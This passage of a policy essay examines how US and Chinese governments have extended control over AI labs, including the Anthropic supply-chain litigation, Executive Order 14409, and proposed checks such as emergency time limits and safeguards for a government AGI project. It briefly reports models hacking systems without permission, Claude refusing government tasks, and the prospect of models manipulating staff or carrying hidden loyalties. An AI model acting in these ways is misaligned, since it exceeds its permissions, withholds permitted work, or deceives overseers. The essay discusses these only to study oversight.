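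Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts because cases under the 2018 law go straight to a federal appeals court in Washington, as the company explains in a brief (Anthropic, 2026). In California, Lin blocked in March the designation made under the 2010 law, and on August 27 she ruled for the company on almost every claim. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, had given it no hearing beforehand, and had broken the 2010 law.

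Much of her reasoning concerned the order of events. The Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance, and had recorded no supply chain concern before the ultimatum expired. The four-page memo justifying the designation came one business day after Hegseth announced it. The memo's author, Emil Michael, was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic, although the department's rules called for a risk assessment by its intelligence chief. The day after the designation became final, Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In court, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, since the company cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it.

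Congress was also supposed to check such decisions. The 2010 law requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical notices that did not discuss any milder measures. Lin counted this against the designation, but she rejected Anthropic's separate argument that Trump had violated the separation of powers. She also left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier.

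A month later, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for its decision. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had refused tasks from government users more than once. A recent dispute over whether Anthropic's contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work as needed. The majority thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions about regulation.

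The courts read some of the same incidents very differently. Lin noted that one set of refusals happened because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic worked to fix the problem. She also found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the operation overseas. The most important disagreement for other companies is about what counts as a risk. Lin thought a supplier who bargains openly over terms is not a saboteur, while the appeals court thought doubt about whether a product will do what the military needs can be enough to make its supplier a risk. All the leading labs train their models to refuse some requests, so by the appeals court's reasoning the Pentagon could probably exclude any of them.

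War also helped the government's case. In April the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". Because that conflict was with Iran, the ruling is stronger evidence that actual fighting makes judges more deferential than that rivalry with China does.

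Neither ruling is final. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported that Anthropic had asked the appeals court to reconsider, warning that companies could otherwise face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, November 20, 2026) said the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal the California ruling. Unless a higher court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but it can't forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on anything else.

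Retired officers, 149 former judges, industry associations and employees of OpenAI and Google all supported Anthropic in the Washington case. Anthropic could also afford a long fight against a measure that it estimated would have cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, whereas a smaller supplier might have signed.

### Executive Order 14409 and the June export controls

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and the White House began to draft an order on how the government would examine such models before release. Trump pulled an early version on May 21, reportedly because he feared it would hold back American labs in their competition with Chinese ones. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), that draft would have asked developers to share models with the government for up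 to 90 days. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, asked for 30. The law firm Jones Walker takes the shorter period as a sign that critics of the review thought it would hurt competitiveness, and points out that the order gives the government no power to stop a release.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the order's stages. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, leads a classified process for measuring how well models can attack and defend computer systems. Its director decides which models are "covered frontier models", according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for 30 days before they share it with trusted partners, such as companies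 that run critical infrastructure. The order expressly states that it does not create a licence, but Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that companies could come to feel obliged to follow its voluntary procedures.

On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and both went offline worldwide for 18 days. Export controls restrict access by foreigners, but a company that can't check every user's nationality may have to switch a model off for everyone. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI had planned a wider launch but limited it at the government's request. In July the administration approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De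 Facto Licensing System*, which recounts these events, calls the arrangement voluntary in name only.

The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of Trump. Adam Conner wrote both its piece and the article in the legal publication Lawfare that made the same charge, so the two are not independent. The charge also came from outside the left. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, called the order de facto mandatory licensing in June. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He objects mainly to the president's power to act alone and in secret.

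The administration reportedly finished its framework for covered models in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether a lab that took part could share its models with foreign governments. Several senators had written to the administration for answers. As an example of what could go wrong, Conner says officials could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but it would be hard to find out while the framework is unpublished.

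Critics have also attacked the order from opposite directions. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that it relies on broad executive discretion and avoids both ordinary rulemaking and accountability in court. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order begins to build a workable system but should have made it mandatory. A statute with published tests and a right to appeal could satisfy both. Under the present order, participation is voluntary on paper, but a company that declines has no clear rules to protect it from what officials might do next.

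### Government stakes, a company accord and a new task force

The administration has also sought influence through ownership. In August 2025 it took almost 10 percent of the chip maker Intel, largely in exchange for grants that Congress had created to bring chip production back to the United States. Officials cited national security and a fair return for taxpayers. Talks about stakes in AI companies have followed, but the 5 percent that OpenAI has offered would not let the government outvote other shareholders. Most of the government's influence would still come from its power to cancel contracts and delay releases.

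AI companies reached a voluntary accord in September 2026, three months after the export controls on Anthropic. Such promises are hard to interpret, because firms might make them out of agreement or because they have seen what can happen to a firm that doesn't cooperate. The Pentagon has also threatened to use export controls. A threat can be more useful to officials than an order, because if the company gives in, there is no order for a judge to review.

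In the autumn, rivalry again became the main official reason. On September 29 Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which announces an "era of super intelligence". On October 4 he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal efforts and keep America ahead of the world, as ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) reported. The director of national intelligence leads the force.

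A president can usually reorganize work within the executive branch without a vote in Congress, and a task force that coordinates agencies does not by itself gain power over companies. The choice of leader may matter more. The NSA now measures models and the director of national intelligence coordinates policy, which gives intelligence officials two of the most important jobs in American AI policy. These officials are used to working in secret, and Congress oversees them mainly through two committees that do much of their work in closed sessions.

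### How much control China already had

The Communist Party had power over private technology companies well before the present AI race. Chinese company law has recognized party organizations inside firms since 1993, and the party's constitution calls for one wherever at least three party members work. A 2017 law requires organizations and citizens to assist the intelligence services. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group, less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticized them. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to name one of its three directors.

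China's first rules on AI were mostly about controlling information. The internet regulator's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared and the United States imposed its main chip controls. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of shaping opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The models' output must uphold "core socialist values". Regulators issued these rules under existing laws on data and online security. Chinese labs had therefore been under something like licensing for almost three years before the American export controls of June 2026.

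Competition weakened the 2023 rules. The first draft covered research as well as public services, and would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate. After companies and scholars objected that this would hold back innovation, the regulator exempted models not offered to the public and asked companies only to try to improve their data.

Rivalry with the United States better explains what the Chinese Communist Party has done about science policy, chips and travel. In March 2023 it created a Central Science and Technology Commission, which moved control of science policy from a government ministry towards the party leadership. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping called for the whole nation to mobilize for self-reliance in AI. Later that year regulators reportedly told large companies to stop buying some of the chips Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and told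 state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips. Officials also reportedly advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to travel to the United States. The chip and travel measures took decisions away from companies and their staff, and Xi's stated aim of self-reliance makes little sense without a foreign rival.

There was some resistance, though rarely open opposition. Many Chinese developers preferred Nvidia's chips, and some used data centres abroad to get access to them. A Chinese lab would have little hope of winning a lawsuit against the defence ministry, so the lack of lawsuits is weak evidence that companies accept the party's demands.

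Rivalry has also made the party more welcoming to private business. In February 2025 Xi met leading entrepreneurs, including Ma and the founder of DeepSeek, whose models had just surprised observers worldwide. A law that promises private companies equal treatment took effect in May. The party needed the companies' talent, much as early modern rulers needed merchants' money, but it has not in return given the companies any formal power to refuse its demands.

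China still has no general AI law. The government put one on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then turned to narrower measures, such as a passage on AI in an amended cybersecurity law that took effect in January 2026. On November 3, 2026, the national planning agency announced that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). It is unclear from the announcement who would gain power. A statute could give regulators new authority over labs, or make their existing authority more predictable by writing down what they now decide case by case.

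China's legislature and courts did not restrain the party before the AI race, so they had little power to lose, and a shift of power from them to the party would be almost impossible to observe. If rivalry has centralized power in China, it has moved it from companies to the state and from ministries to the party.

### The measures compared

Several entries in the table simplify, especially where officials gave more than one reason.

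| Measure | Who gained power over whom | Legal basis | Main official reason | Resistance and latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Energy Department over federal labs and data | Executive order | Rivalry | Little resistance; depends on money from Congress |
| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | President over states and Congress | Executive order | Rivalry | Governors of both parties objected; no general ban from Congress |
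| Action against Anthropic, February 2026 | Executive over a company | Procurement laws of 2010 and 2018 | Military control of operations | One court blocked part of it, another upheld part |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | NSA and White House over labs | Executive order; voluntary on paper | Safety from hacking, and rivalry | Senators asked questions; framework still unpublished in October |
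| Export controls on Mythos and Fable, June 2026 | Commerce Department over a company | Export control law | Security | Models offline for 18 days |
| Stakes in AI companies | Executive over companies | Deals with each company | Sharing the gains, and security | Free-market groups object; talks on AI labs |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Intelligence chief over other agencies | President's control of the executive | Rivalry | Too new to judge |
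| China's generative AI rules, 2023 | Regulators over companies | Regulation under existing laws | Control of information | Companies won a looser final version |
| China's limits on Nvidia chips, 2025 | State over companies' purchases | Official guidance | Self-reliance | Many developers preferred Nvidia |
| China's planned AI legislation, November 2026 | Unclear | Not yet law | Safety | No general AI law yet |

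None of these measures moved AI development from many labs to one. The American ones mainly strengthened the executive, usually through powers it already had. American officials cited rivalry for a research programme, a task force and an attempt to loosen regulation, but gave other reasons when they cut off a company or took its models offline. This looks almost the reverse of what the bellicist thesis would predict, which is that the strongest measures would come where officials talked most about the foreign rival.

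### Rivalry as an argument against control

During 2025 and early 2026, American officials cited competition with China mainly as a reason not to regulate AI companies. Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. The order against state laws, the withdrawn draft in May and the shorter review period all followed the same reasoning, that rules slow companies down and help a rival. Chinese companies argued similarly against the 2023 draft rules, with some success. Rivalry pushed both governments to help their developers, and in this period that often meant regulating them less. Because private money pays for most of the American effort, the US government can compete just by removing obstacles for the labs.

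Some demands for public control have little to do with competition with China. Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for half-ownership of the leading AI firms, for instance, is meant to give the public a share of the wealth those firms create. He could make the same argument if the United States had no competitors. If Congress enacted his plan, it would centralize more economic power in the national government than anything in the table, but it would be a mistake to count that as an effect of the race.

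Safety incidents have also moved policy. Mythos led the White House to reconsider an approach it had defended for more than a year, and labs have since disclosed several cases in which their models hacked other systems without permission. The Center for American Progress, which opposes the administration's methods, cites these cases to argue that Congress should give the president a limited power to restrict dangerous models. Safety and rivalry are hard to separate, because officials who fear a model's hacking ability partly fear that foreign states will use it.

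### Telling a cause from a pretext

Officials who want more power may cite a rival whether or not it motivates them. Rivalry is a cause if they would not have acted without the rival, and a pretext if they would have wanted the same power anyway and the rival only gave them a respectable reason. Sometimes officials have other motives but succeed only because legislators, judges or voters fear the rival, in which case rivalry is both a pretext and part of the cause.

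If rivalry led directly to central control, we would expect the US government to have tightened its control over American labs at least somewhat soon after DeepSeek's success in January 2025, the clearest surprise from a Chinese lab. Instead, the administration kept loosening the rules. It tightened control more than a year later, after an advance by an American lab. This suggests that the power of the models did more than Chinese progress to bring the labs under closer control. But one case is weak evidence, and the government might respond differently if a Chinese lab took the lead.

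Officials' willingness to give something up for the race is also evidence of how much it motivates them. On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to China if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. Three days later, he cited the race in his order against state laws. A government that put the race above everything else would be unlikely to sell its rival chips that help it compete. The administration argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That argument may have been sincere, and the stricter export rule of November 2026 fits a government that takes the contest more seriously. But the race was probably not the administration's only reason for overriding state legislatures, since that same week it was willing to compromise on the race for a share of chip revenue.

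Equal treatment is a better test of motive, because a real danger should lead officials to treat similar companies alike. Suppose a government worried only about security would single out one of several equally capable labs 20 percent of the time, while a government that wanted to punish a critic would do so 80 percent of the time. If an observer thought the two motives equally likely and then saw one lab singled out, they should raise the probability that the motive was punishment from 50 to 80 percent. But if that lab's model was much more dangerous than the others, both governments would single it out, and the probability should stay at 50 percent.

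This is why the classified tests matter. Commerce restricted Anthropic's models by order, while OpenAI received a request. Mythos may have deserved stricter treatment, but Adam Thierer suspected otherwise. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), he said the administration's priorities had apparently shifted to "taking down Anthropic". If the NSA published even a rough ranking of the models it had tested, outsiders could check whether the strictest measures fell on the most capable models or on the company the administration liked least.

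Documents can also help, if officials wrote them before deciding. The Pentagon's memo on Anthropic came after the decision, and Lin found that its reasons appeared pretextual. She found no sign of an internal assessment from January 2026 warning of a dangerous supplier, which would have helped the government's case considerably. Her finding on pretext concerns national security in general, since the government never claimed that Anthropic was working for China. The appeals court took a more favourable view of the Pentagon's reasons under the 2018 law.

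Comparing AI with other areas of policy gives mixed evidence that rivalry is the cause. In 2025 the administration used contracts, security clearances and research grants to pressure law firms and universities that had displeased the president. Its treatment of Anthropic looks much like this, which makes AI rivalry a less convincing explanation, because the same behaviour appeared without it. The comparison does support rivalry as a cause in the case of chips, because the US government has controlled exports of advanced chips to China under presidents of both parties since 2022, and no comparable policy exists for products with no military use.

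These tests have to be different for China, because its leaders have few people they would need to persuade with a pretext. The most useful evidence would be how the party treats AI companies compared with companies in sectors it also controls but that matter less to the rivalry, such as private tutoring and video games, both of which it cracked down on in 2021. If the party now gives AI companies more freedom than those sectors in business decisions but less in their choice of chips and foreign partners, rivalry is probably shaping its control over them. Its known conduct since 2023 fits that pattern fairly well.

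Evidence of what happens when the threat eases is the hardest to get. If Washington and Beijing reached an agreement that both could verify, controls that existed because of the race should loosen, at least somewhat. The NSA's tests would still have reason to continue, since criminals could misuse a model that hacks well. But if the Super Intelligence Force kept growing after the rival had stopped racing, its stated purpose would no longer explain the growth.

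## Which checks can hold under rivalry

Officials who take power over AI for sincere reasons can still make mistakes or misuse it, so it matters whether anyone else can stop them. Lawyers disagree about how hard courts and legislatures should try to restrain them during an emergency.

### Deference or expiry

In their 2007 book *Terror in the Balance*, the American legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that other institutions should usually defer to the executive in an emergency. The government then has to trade some liberty for security quickly, and the executive has the intelligence, staff and speed to do so. Judges have much less of each, so they are likely to do more harm than good when they overrule it. Posner and Vermeule think judges should uphold any measure that has a rational basis, which is roughly what judges have done in past emergencies.

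A review from the Brennan Center for Justice lists three objections that the work it reviews tries to answer: that frightened officials panic, that elected majorities put the burden on minorities, and that emergencies permanently increase executive power. The review calls the answers cogent but doubts that the argument is as neutral as the work claims.

Their case is strongest for a short crisis in which the executive knows more than anyone else and is honest about what it knows. In 1944 the executive knew more than the Supreme Court but was not honest with it. The Court upheld the conviction of Fred Korematsu, who had defied a military order removing Japanese Americans from the West Coast. A federal judge threw out the conviction in 1983, after researchers found that government lawyers had withheld intelligence that contradicted the army's claims.

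AI weakens the case for deference further, because the labs often know more about their models than officials do. Courts have also tended to reassert themselves only after a crisis has passed, and a rivalry with China could last decades.

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a different answer in 2004. He agrees that a government must act fast and visibly after a terrorist attack. He relies on the legislature and time limits to restrain it, and doesn't expect judges to do so, since even Justice Hugo Black, a great defender of civil liberties, ruled against Korematsu. He took the idea from the Roman Republic, where a dictator served for at most six months and depended on the Senate for money, and the consul who appointed him could not choose himself. Rome had about ninety dictators in the three centuries of the original office, and none overstayed.

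In Ackerman's version, the executive can act alone for a week, or two weeks if the legislature is not in session. The emergency then ends unless a majority of legislators extends it for two or three months. The next two-month extension needs 60 percent of the votes, the one after that 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent. A president who knows the opposition will soon be able to end the emergency has a reason to use emergency powers with restraint.

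### Ackerman's schedule in an AI emergency

Suppose that on March 1 a foreign state uses a stolen American model to shut down several banks' payment systems. The president declares an emergency that lets the government take over computing power in private data centres and stop companies from releasing new models. Suppose also that both houses of Congress must approve each extension of the emergency. The votes in favour shown in the table are invented.

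| Date | Share needed | House votes (of 435) | Senate votes (of 100) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | None | None | None | President acts alone for a week |
| March 8 | Majority | 402; needs 218 | 93; needs 51 | Extended to May 8 |
| May 8 | 60% | 320; needs 261 | 72; needs 60 | Extended to July 8 |
| July 8 | 70% | 298; needs 305 | 66; needs 70 | Emergency ends |

If the July vote had passed, each extension from September 8 would have needed the votes of 348 representatives and 80 senators. Any 21 senators could have ended the emergency by refusing to extend it. Under current law, Congress needs 67 senators and 290 representatives to end an emergency over the president's veto, if every member votes.

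The president could declare a new emergency after July 8, but the threshold would stay at 70 percent for two months, then drop to 60 percent, and return to a simple majority in November.

Ackerman would also give the party that does not hold the presidency a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, and give those committees full access to the executive's documents. In an AI emergency, this would let people outside the executive judge whether the danger had passed. An inquiry led by the opposition would report on the emergency within a year of its end.

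The schedule fits AI imperfectly. Ackerman designed it for the power to detain suspects, whom a government can release when the emergency ends. A model that the government had trained on other people's computers would still exist after the emergency ended. The law would have to specify in advance who kept the weights, and for what purposes. Two months is also a long time if AI improves every week.

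The thresholds for extending a state of emergency have to exceed the share of seats one party can win. South Africa's constitution requires 60 percent for later extensions, but when Ackerman wrote, the African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats and could have met that threshold alone. An ordinary American law could set these thresholds, but a later Congress and president could repeal it, so only a constitutional amendment would make them secure.

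Ackerman limits his argument to attacks that kill many people but cannot replace the government. He accepts that a state fighting for its survival may need much wider powers. Supporters of an AI race believe superintelligence could threaten a country's survival, and if they are right, his argument gives less support to strict limits. He could reply that such a great danger should persuade 80 percent of legislators. That is plausible after an invasion, but less so when the evidence is a disputed forecast about a foreign lab.

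The schedule would also miss most of what the US government has done about AI since 2025, because officials have mainly used contracts, export controls and ordinary executive orders. To cover these actions, Congress would have to attach expiry dates to particular powers, whether or not the president had declared an emergency.

### The steel seizure and Jackson's three categories

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills because steelworkers were about to strike. A district judge blocked the seizure, an appeals court suspended that decision, and in June the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. The government returned the mills, and the workers struck for more than seven weeks.

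The most influential opinion came from Robert Jackson, one of the six. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, sorted presidential actions by what Congress had said about them. Applied to AI, his categories look like this:

- Congress has authorized the action. The president's power is then at its greatest. An example is a priority order for chips under the Defense Production Act.
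- Congress has said nothing. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the result depends on events more than on theory. The voluntary review of new models under Executive Order 14409 probably belongs here.
- Congress has expressly or implicitly opposed the action. The president's power is then at its weakest. Seizing a frontier lab might belong here, because Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953.

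Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had already provided three other courses of action and Truman had used none. The first, the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, was meant to protect the wider economy and let a court halt a strike temporarily. The other two let the government take property for its own needs, either by condemning a plant and paying compensation or by seizing one that had refused an obligatory government order. The legality of seizing an AI lab might therefore depend on whether the lab had first refused such an order and whether a law of this kind still covered it.

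Truman's lawyers argued that he could take the mills because he had sent troops to Korea and the troops needed steel. Jackson found this argument alarming because it would let presidents increase their power at home by starting military ventures abroad. A president who escalated an AI race could make the same argument about computing power. Jackson was willing to give the commander in chief wide freedom to act against foreign enemies, but no such freedom to use military power in a lawful dispute at home.

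Jackson also looked at how other countries had used emergency powers. German governments suspended rights under the Weimar constitution more than 250 times in 13 years, and Hitler then had them suspended permanently. Britain fought both world wars with sweeping emergency powers, but Parliament granted them and could dismiss the ministers who used them. Jackson concluded that emergency powers are compatible with free government only if someone other than the executive controls them.

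Jackson had once defended strong presidential power as a senior official under Roosevelt. The Jackson List's *Kim Lane Scheppele's Jackson Lecture at Chautauqua Institution* (2025) reports the Princeton professor's argument that prosecuting Nazi leaders at Nuremberg changed Jackson's mind.

The steel case was easier for the courts than many AI cases would be. Everyone could see that the government had taken the mills, and the owners could afford to sue. The decision also offers little protection against powers that Congress has already given the executive branch.

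### Why power has moved to the president

The *Youngstown* ruling has restrained presidents less than Jackson's opinion might suggest. *Concentration of Power in the Executive* (Koh, 2025) attributes this to the constant sense of threat and to the way the presidency and Congress work. Presidents can act quickly and in secret, and members of Congress can avoid blame for risky decisions by leaving them to the president. Executive lawyers also cite an older case, *Curtiss-Wright* (1936), in which the Supreme Court called the president the "sole organ" of the federal government in foreign affairs.

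Koh has served under four presidents and saw the balance of power shift within the executive too. He used to attend meetings with one lawyer from each department, but later found one each from State and Justice and as many as ten from defence and intelligence agencies. He adds that presidents can use AI, cyberweapons and special forces with almost no oversight from Congress.

Weak presidents contribute to the pattern as well as strong ones. They act alone because they doubt Congress would support them, as Truman did when he seized the steel mills. Koh is a severe critic of Trump, but he also faults Biden, in whose administration he served, for governing mainly by executive order.

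Koh's explanation makes the growth of executive power look almost automatic, but his own evidence is more mixed. Lower courts issued more than a hundred rulings against the administration early in Trump's second term, and Koh thinks it is too early to say that the Constitution's division of power has changed for good. If Congress's silence is the main problem, a law that set clear limits on the president's powers over AI would help, because under Jackson's framework a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress.

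### Money, courts and states

Congress's control of spending weakens when private investors pay for most of the AI that the government wants. Presidents can also get around Congress when it refuses them money. During Trump's first term, Congress approved $1.375 billion for a border wall, and he declared that he would spend up to $8.1 billion from other funds. The House sued, but according to Koh the case ended without a final ruling after Biden won the presidency. Congress could regain some control over AI by treating company shares, free computing power and free access to models like money, so that agencies would need its permission to accept them.

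Courts can check whether officials followed the rules more easily than they can judge secret facts. A judge can't easily decide whether a model is too dangerous to release if the tests are classified and few people understand them, but can check whether officials wrote down their reasons before acting, considered milder measures and informed the right committees. The California ruling in the Anthropic litigation relied heavily on evidence of this kind. Congress could strengthen this review by requiring written reasons within days and by letting lawyers with security clearances argue against the government. The court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance has been able to call on a panel of outside lawyers since 2015.

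Even so, a lawsuit usually takes months, and somebody has to bring it. A court can more easily restore a contract or reopen a market than undo what the government has already learned from a model.

American states have some protection that federal agencies lack, because the president cannot dismiss a governor. The Supreme Court has held since 1997 that the federal government may not order state officials to carry out a federal programme. States and cities also issue many of the permits data centres need. An AI race gives the federal government a reason to override them, and a federal project could avoid local permits by building on a military base, an option raised in one proposal for an AGI programme.

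States are therefore much better at checking companies than at checking the federal government. They can require a lab to publish its safety tests, but they cannot inspect a classified federal site. If the government moved the most capable AI into a project of its own, the states would lose most of their influence over it. Chinese provinces already have little independence, since the Communist Party chooses their leaders.

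### Companies and officials who can refuse

Having several independent labs offers some protection against a government that abuses AI, but it is better for exposing an unlawful order than for blocking it. Suppose five labs each have a 30 percent chance of refusing the order and decide independently. The chance that at least one refuses is 83 percent, and that lab could warn Congress and the public. The chance that all five refuse is 0.2 percent, and the government may need just one to comply. With a single lab, the chance of a refusal would be 30 percent, but a refusal would stop the government.

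Real labs would not decide independently, since punishing one would frighten the others. To act as a check, they also have to be free to say what the government asked them to do. Secrecy rules for an AI race could take that freedom away even if every lab remained a private company.

Officials and soldiers can also refuse to take part, or tell the public what is happening. Fisher (2025) warns in *Liberty by Design* that automation would remove these "implicit guardrails". If each participant in an illegal surveillance programme has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, a programme that needs 1,000 people will almost certainly be exposed. If AI reduces the staff to 20, the chance of exposure falls to 18 percent.

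Fisher treats the race with China as a matter of survival and wants the United States to automate its army and government. He would give Congress and the courts their own AI at the same time, to help them supervise a much faster executive. The AI could help a small congressional staff read millions of records. But the executive could still withhold the records, and Congress would need to be sure that nobody had given its AI a hidden loyalty to the president or to the company that built it.

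Another option is to keep people in the decisions that matter most for freedom at home. A law could require officials from several bodies to approve any use of AI to read citizens' messages, direct police or use force inside the country. Rivalry is a weak reason to reject such a rule, because a country will not lose a race with China by making an official wait for a warrant. Delay matters more in combat, where an army may lose a battle because a person takes a minute to approve a shot. Jackson's distinction between power used abroad and at home is therefore still useful.

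The people who give approval would need protection from dismissal. Koh notes that Trump fired seventeen inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, and the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force, who advise commanders on whether orders are lawful.

### Checks inside a government project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the most detailed plan for safeguards within a single American AGI project. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should create one. Her plan makes it easier to stop work than to continue it. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting a designated person, whom the project would keep away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The president could also order a halt, but a civilian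 board of technical experts would have the final say on whether work resumed after a pause requested by staff.

Congress would give the board legal authority over the project's main decisions. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each important step: starting to train a model, moving to later stages of training, using the model inside the project, and giving it access to more systems or data. Before each vote, the technical team would have to show that going ahead was safe.

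Hastings-Woodhouse borrows from industries in which junior staff can stop dangerous work. Toyota lets workers halt a production line, and airlines train junior crew members to challenge captains. Her plan also includes a channel for dissent modelled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three reviews an employee's technical objection. A representative could speak for employees who want to remain anonymous. She admits a spy could abuse the power to pause work, but thinks requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour would limit the damage.

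These rules would add checks to a project that otherwise concentrates power in the executive, but they mostly guard against accidents. A model could pass every safety test and still help a president spy on opponents. Hastings-Woodhouse does want the project to plan for an internal power grab, but a board of AI experts may not be the best judge of one. Its members would also need protection from dismissal by the president.

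An outside body with subpoena power could watch for misuse without giving the executive any new power. The best American precedent is the Senate committee on war production that Harry Truman led from 1941, which exposed waste and poor workmanship by military contractors. But in 1943 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, asked Truman to stop investigating some secret plants that belonged to the Manhattan Project, and Truman agreed. A similar body for AI would therefore need the right to know that every programme exists, and the power to demand documents from both agencies and labs. Its work should continue for at least a year after any emergency powers expire, so that officials know someone will examine what they did.

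*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a broader scheme that treats some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses. The four would limit one another, much as the branches and levels of a federal government do. The paper also points out that regulators tend to intervene after developers have made the important design choices. But an AI system under the president's control would not be a separate actor that could restrain the president. The scheme could help people notice who is gaining power, but it does not by itself give anyone the means to stop them.

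### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals

Congress has written many AI bills but passed few. By mid-September 2026, 11 had cleared committee since the start of the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals that now lead the debate over regulating frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. That is a large change since June, when a draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September a coalition letter published by Americans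 for Responsible Innovation (2026) had asked the Senate for binding federal standards that left states free to go further.

| Proposal | Power it would give the executive | Limits on that power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Evaluates models and can block dangerous ones; sets no binding safety standards | Stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Must approve advanced models before release | Stronger state laws survive |
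| SAFE AI Act (draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Places evaluators in labs, can stop models in an emergency and can limit how fast capabilities grow | Promised due process; stronger state laws survive; liability for harm to third parties |

Each proposal would add a check on companies, but it would also give the executive more power over them, because the Commerce Department answers to the president. The FRONTIER Act would probably add the least executive power and the MONITOR Act the most. Under the MONITOR Act, a president could hurt a disfavoured lab by leaving its application unanswered. If officials instead had to issue an order to block a model, the company could challenge that order in court. Congress could limit delay by treating silence after 60 days as approval, but a dangerous model might then reach the public because the testers had fallen behind.

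The SAFE AI Act combines wide executive power with more ways to contest it. Its sponsors promise "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, along with strong oversight and due process (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Its liability rules could also let courts punish careless developers without waiting for the president to act. The strength of these checks will depend largely on how the final text defines an emergency, how long an order could last and how soon a judge would review it. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

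A law that grants power to the executive can still restrain it if the executive is already acting without clear rules. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as in effect formalizing the administration's current approach. They also report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Published tests, deadlines and a right of appeal would let companies and judges hold officials to set rules.

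### Slowing the race by agreement

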